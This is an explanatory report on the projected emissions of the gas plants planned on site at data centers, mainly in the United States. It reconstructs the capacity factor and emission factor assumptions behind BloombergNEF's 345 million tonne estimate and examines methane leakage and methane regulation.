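# Climate impact of the 181 GW of gas power planned on site at data centers

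## What BloombergNEF reported and why data centers plan their own gas plants

On 11 November 2026, the energy research firm BloombergNEF reported that companies worldwide had announced plans for 181 gigawatts of gas-fired power plants at data centers, the buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence. About 165 gigawatts would be in the United States. BloombergNEF estimated that the US plants would emit the equivalent of 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if developers built and ran them all.

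The figure of 345 million tonnes covers only the 165 gigawatts that companies plan in the United States, not all 181. The 16 gigawatts planned in other countries would add more emissions.

Both the gas count and the emissions estimate come from BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), where they take up only a few pages. The report, mainly a policy study, compares the rules for connecting data centers to the public grid across 17 markets. It argues that in rich countries faster connections are the best way to keep developers from building their own gas plants. Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's charitable foundation, commissioned the report, and Bloomberg LP, the company he founded, owns BloombergNEF. BloombergNEF had been publishing earlier versions of the gas count since March, so it did not produce the number just for this report, though a large count does help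 the report's case for faster connections.

The count covers data centers of every kind, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), so the 181 GW cannot all be attributed to AI. AI will probably account for much of it, though, since BloombergNEF expects training and running AI models to take up more than half of US data center capacity. The total, which the industry calls a pipeline, combines proposed plants at very different stages and on different timelines. BloombergNEF offers it as a sign of how large the build-out could become, not as a forecast of what developers will finish.

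### Power, energy and CO2-equivalent

An on-site gas plant supplies electricity directly to a data center, without using the public grid. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility's meter.

A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a plant can produce electricity. Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025) equates one gigawatt with the output of a single nuclear reactor, or enough for around 750,000 US homes. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount of electricity a plant produces over time. A 1 GW plant running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would produce 8.76 TWh. BloombergNEF expects the world's data centers to use 2,354 TWh in 2035, about four times what they use now and 7% of global demand. That equals a steady draw of roughly 269 GW.

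A gas plant's emissions depend on how much energy it generates, and an idle plant burns no gas, whatever its capacity. Estimating the tonnes emitted by 181 GW of plants therefore requires an assumption about how much they will run.

A gas plant's nameplate capacity, the total of the figures on its generators' labels, can be higher than the power the plant can reliably deliver. A data center with no grid connection needs spare generators in case one breaks down, and these add to the nameplate total without adding to the power the computers use. Cleanview, a US firm that tracks power plants and data centers, lists the two figures separately where it can find both, as its founder explains in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026).

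The 345 million tonnes figure is in CO2-equivalent (CO2e), a unit that expresses each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a stated period. For a gas plant, methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, is the most important greenhouse gas after carbon dioxide.

### The wait for the grid

Developers would usually prefer to buy power from the grid if they could get it soon. Running their own power station generally costs more, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. Musfika Mishi, an associate at BloombergNEF, told the magazine that speed was the biggest reason for on-site power.

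When a developer applies for a grid connection, planners study what upgrades the new load would require, such as new transmission lines or larger transformers, and someone then has to build them. This takes years, and can take as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon now need 5.3 years to plan and build a data center, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). A developer who waits a decade for a connection could therefore have a finished building without electricity for more than four years.

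In the same July outlook, BloombergNEF forecast that US data center capacity would grow from 118 GW in 2030 to 194 GW in 2035, or about 15 GW a year. It put the most new data center demand that the US grid has ever connected in one year at 10 GW. Even if grid companies matched that record every year, they would fall behind, and on-site plants would have to cover at least part of the difference. Krawczyk, in *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem*, concluded from the outlook that a large shortfall was likely even with data centers' own generators.

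Some of the requests in the queue for grid connections are probably speculative. BloombergNEF reports that the pipeline of requests at Ohio Power Co., a utility, fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after it began to demand financial commitments from large customers who wanted a connection. Serious applicants had presumably been waiting behind many speculative ones. One utility's experience does not show how common this is, but it suggests that part of the delay is administrative and that better rules could shorten it without new power lines.

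Waiting costs money because a data center without electricity earns nothing. The developer has already paid for land, a building and perhaps chips, which lose value as newer and more efficient ones come out. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion in 2026, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. BloombergNEF writes of the "huge financial rewards" of switching a site on early, and those rewards make a higher price per unit of electricity easy to accept. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), had already centered its analysis on "speed-to-power", meaning how fast a site can get electricity for its chips.

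An on-site plant lets the developer leave the queue. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) explains that such projects can go ahead without approval from utilities or from the independent system operators, which are responsible for keeping regional grids reliable. The plants still need environmental permits, but not every company has waited for them. Newsroom America reports that Elon Musk's AI company xAI has used dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis campus since 2024, some of them without permits, and is still in court over it. Powering a data center with on-site turbines was rare at the time.

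Many developers describe their plants as a bridge until the data centers can connect to the grid, but BloombergNEF doubts that they will then switch the plants off.

### Why gas, and which machines

Solar panels that feed only the data center next door need no grid connection study either, so none of this explains why the plants should burn gas. BloombergNEF says renewables have played an extremely small part on site because they take up more land and are not dispatchable, meaning operators cannot call on them at will. The lack of dispatchability adds to the land needed. Data centers draw power around the clock and solar panels produce none at night, so a site that relied on solar alone would need panels with a capacity several times its average demand, plus batteries to store the surplus for the night. A gas plant can run at any hour and takes up only a small part of the site.

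The developers' plans look greener in their public statements than in their paperwork. In most of the press releases Cleanview had seen, developers promised a mix of sources that included renewables. For *Bypassing the Grid*, its first report on the subject, the firm looked instead for permits, site plans and equipment orders. About 75% of the generating equipment it could identify, some 23 GW, ran on natural gas, and almost none of the developers planned to build renewables in the short term. Cleanview could find specific equipment deals for only about two-thirds of the projects, so the true share of gas might be somewhat different. Equipment orders are still a better guide than press releases because developers have to spend money on them.

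Data center developers don't seem to prefer fossil fuel as such. David Pomerantz, who runs a utility watchdog that promotes renewables, told Day and Chediak that the companies were "sort of agnostic if it is clean or dirty" so long as the power came fast. The policy group Energy Innovation has found that renewables and storage could meet the rising demand reliably and at lower cost than gas. That may well be right, but developers already pay extra for speed and are not choosing on cost, which limits how far the finding can persuade them.

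Gas has a bottleneck of its own, however, and it affects which machines developers buy. Cleanview's tracker sorts on-site plants into four technologies:

- A simple-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine, which turns a generator, and lets the hot exhaust escape.
- A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to boil water and drives a second turbine with the steam, so it gets more electricity from the same gas.
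- A reciprocating engine burns gas in cylinders and pushes pistons, much as a truck engine does.
- A fuel cell turns gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without a flame.

Day and Chediak report that developers would prefer combined-cycle plants, but turbines are backlogged for several years, so simple-cycle plants have become one of the most common choices even though they emit more per unit of electricity. Thomas describes other developers using whatever equipment they could get, including gas generators strapped to semitrailers and turbines of a type first designed for aircraft and warships. The hurry pushes developers from the grid to gas, and then from more efficient gas plants to less efficient ones, and both shifts are worse for the climate.

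### How the count grew during 2026

The pipeline BloombergNEF tracks grew quickly over the year, but the published figures cannot all be compared directly because some cover the world and others only the United States.

In March, BloombergNEF reported 2 GW of on-site gas power operating at data centers worldwide and about 114 GW planned, across 115 projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). It compiled the figures from permits, news reports and company announcements. In July, its US outlook put the announced capacity at 124 GW. By August, the US list had 99 plants in 22 states, more than a third of them in Texas, with a combined capacity of 126 GW.

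| Count in 2026 | Area | Announced on-site gas power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Worldwide | about 114 GW | Bloomberg Law |
| July | United States | 124 GW | BloombergNEF |
| August | United States | 126 GW | Day and Chediak |
| November | United States | 165 GW | EconoTimes |
| November | Worldwide | 181 GW | EconoTimes |

The March figure includes other countries, while the July figure covers only the United States, so the 10 GW difference between them understates US growth. Almost 90% of the projects in the March count were in the United States. If those projects were of average size, they came to about 100 GW, and planned US capacity grew by more than 20 GW by July.

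On a like-for-like basis, the worldwide count rose by 59% in eight months, from 114 GW to 181 GW. The US count rose by a third in under four months, from 124 GW to 165 GW, and nearly all of that increase appeared after the August count. It is hard to know how much of this sudden increase reflects new decisions by developers, because BloombergNEF adds a project when it finds a permit or an announcement for it, so a more thorough search would also raise the count.

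Other trackers, which keep their own lists, have also found growth. Cleanview counted about 90 GW of behind-the-meter generation in June and more than 100 GW in October. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, by Martos at Global Energy Monitor, a research group that keeps a worldwide register of power plants, reports that such proposals almost doubled in six months. The trackers agree that the total is growing but differ on its size. Newsroom America gives a US total of just over 115 GW of on-site gas for October, some 50 GW below the figure BloombergNEF published a few weeks later. New announcements in those few weeks would not easily explain so large a gap. More likely, the trackers disagree about how firm a proposal must be to count as a project.

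## How gigawatts become tonnes of CO2

Whichever count of the pipeline is right, the same multiplication turns it into annual emissions:

emissions = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor × emission factor

A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it generates in a year as a share of what it would generate running at full power all year. Its emission factor is the greenhouse gas it releases for each unit of electricity, usually in tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh). A 1 GW plant with a capacity factor of 50% and an emission factor of 0.5 tonnes per MWh would generate 4.38 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 4.38 million MWh, and emit about 2.2 million tonnes a year.

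Analysts can take the capacity from a tracker's list, but they have to assume the capacity factor and the emission factor because developers haven't built most of the plants yet. Errors in these two assumptions can largely cancel out. If the capacity factor is 20% too high and the emission factor is 20% too low, the total will be only 4% too low, so a plausible total doesn't show that either assumption is right.

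Most of the US data on both come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. A plant's capacity factor depends as much on how it is used as on its machinery. EIA's *Monthly generator capacity factor data now available by fuel and technology* (2014) contrasts nuclear plants, which run almost constantly, with simple gas turbines, which mostly run when demand peaks, such as when people use air conditioners in summer. Combined-cycle plants fall in between. According to EIA's *Natural gas combined-cycle power plants increased utilization with improved technology* (2023), their average capacity factor rose from 40% in 2008 to 57% in 2022 because newer, more efficient units were more competitive with other power plants.

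*US Electricity*, a post on a Motley Fool discussion board, lists 2024 capacity factors of 59.7% for combined-cycle plants, 14.7% for simple gas turbines and 20.2% for gas engines. A forum is a weak source, but the combined-cycle figure fits EIA's trend. The low figures for turbines and engines are a poor guide to data centers, because a turbine that a grid operator needs for only a small part of the year could run most of the time if it were a site's only source of power.

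### From the carbon in gas to an emission factor

A power plant's emission factor is the CO2 its fuel gives off per unit of heat, multiplied by the heat the plant needs to make a unit of electricity.

Natural gas releases almost the same amount of CO2 per unit of heat whatever the turbine design, because the CO2 comes from the carbon in the fuel. EIA puts the amount at 117.0 pounds per million British thermal units (Btu), a figure also given in the American Geosciences Institute's *How much carbon dioxide is produced when different fuels are burned?* A Btu is the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. Bituminous coal releases 205.7 pounds per million Btu.

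The heat a plant needs varies a great deal. Engineers call it the heat rate, the number of Btu a plant burns to generate one kilowatt-hour (kWh), and a lower heat rate means a more efficient plant. EIA's rule, in *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour when generating electricity*, is to multiply the two quantities and divide by a million. EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* gives 10,999 Btu per kWh for US gas turbines in 2024, so the calculation for a simple-cycle plant is:

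10,999 × 117.0 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.29 pounds of CO2 per kWh

That equals 0.58 kilograms per kWh, or 0.58 tonnes per MWh. The same calculation works for the other machines. Each efficiency figure in the table is 3,412 Btu, the energy in one kilowatt-hour, divided by the machine's heat rate.

| Plant type | Heat rate, 2024 (Btu per kWh) | Efficiency | Emission factor (tonnes of CO2 per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
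| Simple-cycle turbine | 10,999 | 31% | 0.58 |
| Reciprocating engine | 8,924 | 38% | 0.47 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 7,548 | 45% | 0.40 |

A simple-cycle turbine therefore emits about 46% more CO2 than a combined-cycle plant for the same electricity. Engines emit less CO2 than simple-cycle turbines, but they also release unburned methane, which adds to their climate impact.

These are averages from tests at full load. Turbines generally burn more gas per unit of electricity at part load, so real plants can emit more per MWh than these figures. According to EIA's *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation?*, US gas plants generated 1,806 TWh in 2023 and released 790 million tonnes of CO2, which works out to 0.44 tonnes per MWh. This national average is a poor fit for data centers because it is close to the figure for combined-cycle plants, which generate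 most of the country's gas power, while data center developers are mostly ordering other machines.

The climate scientist Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, used Cleanview's tracker to identify the generating equipment planned for off-grid data centers. Weighted by size, about 46% of these data centers would use simple-cycle turbines, 34% engines and 14% fuel cells. Practically none would use on-site combined-cycle plants, and the equipment for the remaining 6% is unclear. If fuel cells emit about as much as combined-cycle plants, as Hausfather's figures indicate, the identified equipment would emit an average of about 0.52 tonnes of CO2 per MWh.

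Hausfather warns that the tracker identifies equipment for only about 30% of planned capacity, so the true average could be quite different. It could be higher because Cleanview found developers buying refurbished turbines from industrial operations, and older turbines tend to burn more gas. It could also be lower if the projects without equipment orders wait for combined-cycle turbines.

### The Bloomberg News estimate of August 2026

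Bloomberg News made an earlier estimate than the 345 million tonnes and published its method. In August, Day and Chediak reported the analysis, which put annual emissions from the US plants then on BloombergNEF's list at 318 million tonnes of CO2. Bloomberg News took the plants' 126 GW of capacity, assumed a capacity factor of between 60% and 100%, and applied the gas consumption of a typical simple-cycle generator. The 318 million tonnes is the result at 60%.

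At full power all year, 126 GW would generate 1,104 TWh, and at a capacity factor of 60% it would generate 662 TWh. Dividing 318 million tonnes by 662 TWh gives 0.48 tonnes per MWh, which must be roughly the emission factor that Bloomberg News used but didn't publish. At that rate, the plants would emit about 530 million tonnes if they ran at full power all year. This is consistent with the article's statement that, at full power, they could raise US power sector emissions, which were 1,485 million tonnes in 2025, by as much as a third.

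An emission factor of 0.48 is low for a simple-cycle turbine. It implies a heat rate of about 9,050 Btu per kWh, much closer to EIA's average for engines than to its average for turbines. Bloomberg News may have assumed a new turbine, while EIA's turbine average includes decades-old machines. At EIA's turbine average, the same 662 TWh would produce about 387 million tonnes, 22% more than the published estimate.

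Day and Chediak call the 60% capacity factor an industry average. It matches the average for combined-cycle plants, while simple-cycle turbines on the grid run at roughly 15%. Bloomberg News seems to have combined the capacity factor of one kind of plant with the fuel consumption of another. This is partly justified, because a turbine that powers a data center does the steady work that combined-cycle plants do on the grid. But combined-cycle plants on the grid often stand idle because another plant can supply the power more cheaply, and an off-grid data center has no other plant to draw on. The 60% is a reasonable placeholder, but it comes from the electricity market rather than from data on how data centers use their generators.

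No fleet could run at 100% of its capacity all year, because turbines have to stop for maintenance and data centers don't draw their maximum power every hour. The 530 million tonnes is therefore an upper limit for that list of plants and that emission factor.

### Working backwards from 345 million tonnes

Three months later, BloombergNEF published its own estimate of 345 million tonnes for 165 GW, or 2.1 million tonnes per gigawatt, compared with 2.5 million in August. The capacity on the list had grown by 31%, but the emissions estimate had grown by only 8%. The August method would have given about 416 million tonnes for 165 GW.

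BloombergNEF must have used different assumptions for the whole list, because cleaner projects added between the two estimates can't explain the difference. If the original 126 GW still accounted for 318 million tonnes, the other 39 GW would emit just 27 million. Even if the added projects all used efficient combined-cycle plants, they would have to run at about 20% of capacity, which makes no sense for a data center's main power supply. The different assumptions are unsurprising, since the August figure came from journalists at Bloomberg News, who used BloombergNEF's capacity data but did their own calculation.

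The published totals reveal the product of the two assumptions, but not each one separately. At full power, 165 GW would generate 1,445 TWh a year. Dividing 345 million tonnes by that gives 0.239, so the capacity factor times the emission factor must equal about 0.239. Two simple combinations fit:

- a capacity factor of about 50% with the August emission factor of 0.48, or
- the August capacity factor of 60% with an emission factor of 0.40, the average for combined-cycle plants.

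Both are inferred from the totals, and BloombergNEF has not stated either as an assumption. But average combined-cycle plants have the lowest emission factor of the three types in EIA's data, so BloombergNEF cannot have assumed that the plants run for much more than the equivalent of 60% of the time at full power. Its estimate of 345 million tonnes is not a worst case in which every generator runs around the clock, whatever its exact method.

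Lower use is the more likely explanation. An emission factor of 0.40 would require almost the entire fleet to be combined-cycle plants or fuel cells, and Newsroom America reports that few of the planned facilities will use combined-cycle turbines. The equipment Cleanview has identified implies a factor of 0.52, which would put the capacity factor at about 46%. EIA's average for simple-cycle turbines would put it at 41%.

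Comparing the on-site plants with the grid gives another check on the capacity factor. According to Newsroom America, BloombergNEF's 345 million tonnes is 152 million more than the data centers would cause by drawing from the grid, so grid power would cause 193 million tonnes. If both figures cover the same amount of electricity, the on-site plants' emission factor is 1.8 times the grid's. US power plants generated about 4,429 TWh in 2025, according to EIA, and dividing the sector's 1,485 million tonnes of CO2 by that gives 0.34 tonnes per MWh. Multiplying by 1.8 gives an on-site emission factor of about 0.60 tonnes per MWh, which implies a capacity factor of about 40%.

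This result depends on the grid BloombergNEF assumed. Newsroom America dates the 345 million tonnes to 2035, when the grid should be cleaner. An on-site factor of 0.48 would correspond to a grid that emits a fifth less per MWh than in 2025, and a factor of 0.40 to one that emits a third less. Either is possible, so the check is inconclusive, but it does not particularly support the combined-cycle explanation.

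The two estimates may also cover different gases, since Bloomberg News counted CO2 and BloombergNEF counted CO2-equivalent. If BloombergNEF included methane that leaks before the gas reaches the plant, its emission factor would be higher and the implied capacity factor even lower. Hausfather's figure for simple-cycle turbines, including those leaks, is 0.705 tonnes per MWh, which would imply a capacity factor of 34%.

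Another possibility is that BloombergNEF calculated the emissions from an earlier version of its list. For the 126 GW listed in August, 345 million tonnes would be 2.7 million tonnes per gigawatt, which fits the ordinary assumption that plants run at 65% of capacity and emit 0.48 tonnes per MWh. But this is probably not what happened, because the report describes the figure as the emissions of all announced projects, and it would be strange to leave out so much of the capacity.

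### Why spare generators lower the average

Spare generators are probably much of the reason the capacity factor is only 40% or 50%, even though data centers need power day and night. Hausfather notes that off-grid sites need more spare generators than sites on the grid.

Suppose a data center draws 500 MW at its peak and 400 MW on average. Ten 50 MW turbines would cover the peak if none broke down. If the developer buys thirteen to allow for breakdowns, the site has 650 MW of capacity and a capacity factor of 400 ÷ 650, or 62%. With sixteen, it has 800 MW of capacity and a capacity factor of 50%. Either way, the data center uses 3.5 TWh a year and, at EIA's average for simple-cycle turbines, emits about 2 million tonnes of CO2, provided the operators switch off the spare turbines and run the others near full load.

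The three additional turbines add 150 MW to the capacity in a tracker's list but no emissions, so multiplying the larger capacity by an unchanged capacity factor overestimates emissions. If BloombergNEF's figure per gigawatt was lower in November because it allowed for spare units, that would improve on the August method, unless its list already left the spares out, in which case the capacity factor would allow for them a second time.

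Spare turbines add to emissions when operators keep them running at low power so they can take over at once. Every turbine then runs at part load and burns more gas per unit of electricity. A low capacity factor would then come with a higher emission factor, and estimates that lower the first without raising the second would be too low.

The share of spare capacity also depends on the size of the machines. A 500 MW site with two 250 MW turbines needs a spare 250 MW turbine to cover one failure, which adds 50% to its capacity. If the site uses 50 MW turbines instead, the spare adds only 10%. The small engines and turbines that developers are buying in their hurry need proportionally less reserve, and their owners can match output to demand by switching units on and off.

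Some sites use fuels other than gas for backup power. Greenpeace's *Tech companies have promised not to pass on the cost for energy* describes an off-grid power system with 8 gas turbines and 51 diesel generators. If the diesel generators are mainly for emergencies, the gas turbines can have a high capacity factor, because the backup capacity isn't counted in the gas total.

Even without spare turbines, the capacity factor in the example would be 80%, because the data center's average demand was 80% of its peak. New data centers also take time to fill with equipment, so a developer who installs all the generators at the start will have more capacity than the computers can use for the first few years.

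BloombergNEF's own demand forecast makes it unlikely that the whole pipeline will run at high capacity factors. Running at full capacity all year, the 165 GW of US gas plants would generate 61% of the 2,354 TWh that data centers worldwide are forecast to use in 2035. At a capacity factor of 50%, they would generate about 31%, still a very large share for on-site plants in one country.

### How much the total depends on the assumptions

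The table applies EIA's average heat rates to the 165 GW and shows annual emissions in millions of tonnes of CO2, without upstream methane.

| Capacity factor | Combined-cycle (0.40 t/MWh) | Engines (0.47 t/MWh) | Simple-cycle (0.58 t/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 232 | 274 | 337 |
| 50% | 289 | 342 | 422 |
| 60% | 347 | 411 | 506 |
| 80% | 463 | 548 | 675 |
| 100% | 579 | 685 | 844 |

BloombergNEF's 345 million tonnes is close to the table's figures for simple-cycle turbines at 40% utilization, engines at 50% and combined-cycle plants at 60%. The combined-cycle plants would supply data centers with 867 TWh a year, 50% more than the 578 TWh from simple-cycle turbines, for nearly the same emissions.

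Emissions depend more on how much the plants run than on the type of machine. Replacing every combined-cycle plant with a simple-cycle turbine raises total emissions by 46%, while running the plants at 80% of capacity instead of 40% doubles them. It is also harder to reduce the uncertainty about how much the plants will run. Permits and equipment orders can show which machines a developer has bought, but no one can observe how much a plant runs until it has been open for some time.

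Two gas plants in west Texas could emit more than twice as much per gigawatt as BloombergNEF's average of 2.1 million tonnes a year. Day and Chediak report that the plants, one for an Amazon site in Pecos County and one that Chevron is building for Microsoft, could together generate more than 10 GW. Regulatory filings put their combined emissions at up to 45 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, or almost 4.5 million tonnes per gigawatt.

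The campaign group Greenpeace gives a similar figure for Project Matador, a data center complex that Fermi America plans in Amarillo, Texas. The project would have 5,100 MW of gas generation and emit an estimated 23.5 million tons of CO2-equivalent a year, or 4.6 million tons per gigawatt. That is 4.2 million metric tonnes if Greenpeace means US short tons, which are about 9% lighter. At full power all year, average simple-cycle turbines would emit 5.1 million tonnes of CO2 per gigawatt, engines 4.1 million and combined-cycle plants 3.5 million. Both sets of figures therefore imply that the plants would run nearly all the time.

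At the rate in the Texas filings, the whole 165 GW would emit around 740 million tonnes a year. Actual emissions should be lower, particularly at sites with many spare turbines, because applicants for air permits generally state the most that a plant could emit to avoid breaking the law by exceeding the permit. But the filings show that the developers of two of the largest projects want the option of running their plants far harder than BloombergNEF's average implies.

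## Methane leaks and what CO2-equivalent includes

BloombergNEF's figure of 345 million tonnes is in CO2-equivalent, while the emission factors calculated from EIA's heat rates cover only the CO2 from burning gas. The difference is mostly methane that escapes unburned, which warms the climate far more than the CO2 it would have produced in a turbine.

Upstream leakage is gas that escapes from wells, processing plants, compressors and pipelines on its way to the data center. Gas also escapes at the power plant, mainly from reciprocating engines, because the flame doesn't reach all the gas in the cylinders and the unburned gas leaves with the exhaust. Engineers call this engine slip.

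### Why the warming period matters

Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down in the air within a decade or two, while much of the CO2 emitted stays there for centuries. To convert methane into CO2-equivalent, scientists add up the heat that a kilogram of each gas traps over a fixed period and divide methane's total by CO2's. For methane from fossil fuels, the current values from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, are 29.8 over 100 years and 82.5 over 20 years, published in 2021. The same leak therefore counts for almost three times as much over the shorter period. Both values are uncertain by roughly plus or minus a third.

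Governments and most companies use the 100-year value, though national inventories under the Paris Agreement still use an older IPCC figure of 28. The 20-year value is more useful for people concerned about how fast the world warms in the next few decades, and the 100-year value for those concerned about the warming later generations inherit. Neither period is scientifically more correct. If a plant serves only as a bridge to the grid and closes after a few years, most of the warming from its methane will fade by mid-century, but the warming from its CO2 will not.

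### Methane per megawatt-hour

Burning 1 kg of methane produces 2.75 kg of CO2. EIA's average simple-cycle turbine emits 584 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so it burns about 212 kg of gas per megawatt-hour if the gas is assumed to be pure methane.

Hausfather assumes that 2.3% of the methane from US wells leaks before it reaches a generator, a national average from a 2018 study by Alvarez and colleagues. To deliver 212 kg, the wells then have to produce 217 kg, and 5 kg escapes. The leak adds:

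- over 100 years, 5 × 29.8 = 149 kg of CO2-equivalent
- over 20 years, 5 × 82.5 = 412 kg of CO2-equivalent

For engines, Hausfather also counts slip, the methane that passes through unburned, at about 2.8% of the methane going in. The figure comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reporting factors for lean-burn engines, which mix their fuel with more air than it needs to burn. EIA's average engine takes in 172 kg of gas per megawatt-hour. About 4.1 kg leaks upstream, and 4.8 kg slips through the engine, with the slip slightly lowering the engine's CO2 emissions. The table applies the leak and slip rates to EIA's average heat rates, with all figures per megawatt-hour.

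| Plant type | CO2 from burning (kg) | Methane lost (kg) | Total CO2e, 100 years (kg) | Total CO2e, 20 years (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 584 | 5.0 | 733 | 996 |
| Reciprocating engine | 460 | 8.9 | 725 | 1,193 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 401 | 3.4 | 503 | 683 |

Engines emit clearly less CO2 than simple-cycle turbines. With methane included, the two have about the same climate impact over 100 years, but the engines' impact is 20% greater over 20 years.

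Hausfather's own totals, 705 kg for simple-cycle turbines and 740 kg for engines, differ slightly from the table because he took heat rates from manufacturers' data sheets. He finds that methane adds between 70 and 190 kg per megawatt-hour to the gap between on-site plants and the grid. The turbines and engines emit more methane than that, but he subtracts the methane emissions from grid power.

These figures appear to use methane's 100-year value. With the 20-year value, an engine's figure could be 740 kg only if it turned about 62% of its fuel's energy into electricity, and EIA's average is 38%. Over 20 years, methane would widen the gap with the grid by roughly 190 to 530 kg instead.

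The slip rate is a standard reporting factor, not a measurement of the engines data centers are buying. Newer engines may do better, but engines tend to let more methane through when they run below full load. This matters because some developers choose engines to follow sudden swings in demand. Jeff Ferguson, president of the Texas developer Titus Low Carbon Ventures, gave Grist, a climate magazine, that reason for buying them instead of turbines. Titus plans to install hundreds of engines of a few megawatts each. If its operators switch whole engines off when demand falls, the others can stay near full load and the slip should be lower.

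### The Frost Methane estimate

A much higher estimate from a podcast, *Data centers’ looming methane surge* (Kann, 2026), prompted Hausfather's analysis. The guest was Olya Irzak, founder of Frost Methane Labs, which works on cutting methane emissions and so has a commercial interest in the problem. According to Hausfather, the estimate was that 50 GW of new on-site gas could cause 380 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions over 18 months, including leaks. That is 5.1 million tonnes per gigawatt a year, compared with 2.1 million if BloombergNEF's 345 million tonnes is spread over the 165 GW it counts in the United States.

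The estimate of 380 million tonnes doesn't require an extraordinary leakage rate. Running at full power for 18 months, 50 GW would generate 657 TWh, so the estimate works out to 578 kg per megawatt-hour. Average simple-cycle turbines emit slightly more than that from burning gas alone, so 50 GW of them running continuously at full power would reach 380 million tonnes even with no methane leaks.

No fleet runs like that, and at lower output more methane has to leak for emissions to match the estimate. If the turbines ran at 80% of capacity, upstream leakage would have to be 2.2% with the 100-year value or 0.8% with the 20-year value. At 60% of capacity it would have to be 5.7% or 2.1%, and at 50%, 8.3% or 3.2%. Hausfather's 2.3% therefore roughly reproduces the estimate either with the 100-year value and turbines at 80% of capacity, or with the 20-year value and turbines at the 60% that Bloomberg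 News assumed. The total alone doesn't show which of these Irzak had in mind.

The total of 380 million tonnes would be harder to reach if it included only methane. If the plants ran at 80% of capacity and methane's warming were measured over 20 years, turbines would need upstream leakage of about 4%, while engines would reach the total at Hausfather's ordinary rates. If the warming were measured over 100 years, about a tenth of the gas would have to leak before it reached the plants, which is not credible as a national average.

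The running time is probably the weaker part of the estimate. For the estimate to hold, all 50 GW would have to be working from the start of the 18 months, and few of the generators could be spares.

### How much gas leaks before it arrives

Hausfather's 2.3% is in dispute. In 2023, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a US environmental group, chartered a jet with methane sensors and flew it over areas that produce more than 70% of onshore US oil and gas. EDF estimated from the flights that 1.6% of the gas produced was lost, well below 2.3% but more than four times what EPA's inventory showed. Other measurements, for 2021, gave a national average of 2.6%, about twice EPA's inventory.

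Official inventories underestimate emissions partly because they rely heavily on standard emission factors for each type of equipment, which can easily miss the small number of very large leaks that cause much of the total. Aircraft can detect these leaks, but a flight records only what is escaping at that moment, so researchers have to extrapolate to the rest of the year. Satellites pass over repeatedly and can observe basins around the world with the same method. Steven Hamburg of EDF told Inside Climate News that such like-for-like comparisons were exactly what researchers needed (*MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*).

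Loss rates vary more between basins than between estimates of the average. EDF found losses of about 1% in the Appalachian and Haynesville basins, where companies drill mainly for gas and have a strong incentive to sell it. In basins where they drill mainly for oil, such as the Permian in Texas and New Mexico and the Bakken in North Dakota, measurements have ranged from 3% to 6%. The table shows how much each rate adds to the emissions of an average simple-cycle turbine.

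| Upstream leakage | Where the rate comes from | Added over 100 years (kg CO2e/MWh) | Added over 20 years (kg CO2e/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Appalachian and Haynesville basins | 64 | 177 |
| 1.6% | Average of EDF's flights | 103 | 285 |
| 2.3% | Hausfather's national average | 149 | 412 |
| 3% | Low end for oil basins | 196 | 542 |
| 6% | High end for oil basins | 404 | 1,118 |

Once leakage passes about 3.2%, the leaked methane causes more warming over 20 years than the CO2 from the turbine. Hausfather says the national average leakage rate somewhat understates the climate impact of off-grid gas, because many of the data centers are in gas-producing regions with high leakage. Many of the planned plants are in Texas, and those in the west of the state are likely to burn Permian gas.

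Average leakage rates for the Permian basin are a reasonable guide to the methane associated with its gas, but they probably overstate how much more would leak because of a new data center plant. Companies there drill for oil and would keep doing so without the data centers, so part of the leakage should be attributed to oil production. A data center could even reduce emissions at the well if it bought gas that the driller would otherwise burn off or vent for lack of a pipeline. Plants close to the wells also avoid some of the leakage from long-distance pipelines.

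Buyers can try to choose gas with lower leakage. According to SLR Consulting, Meta has asked for offers of certificates for low-methane gas to address the upstream emissions of its on-site power. The certificates cover production, processing, transport and storage, but not methane slip from engines at the data center. They will reduce emissions only if demand for them makes producers fix leaks, since producers whose leakage is already low can sell certificates without changing anything.

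### US methane rules in 2026

Leakage over the life of the plants will also depend on regulation, which the federal government is loosening. In March 2024, under President Biden, EPA adopted methane standards for new oil and gas facilities and guidelines for states to regulate existing ones. EPA made a first, narrow revision to that rule in April 2026 (*2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry*, 2026) and proposed a much broader one on 27 October.

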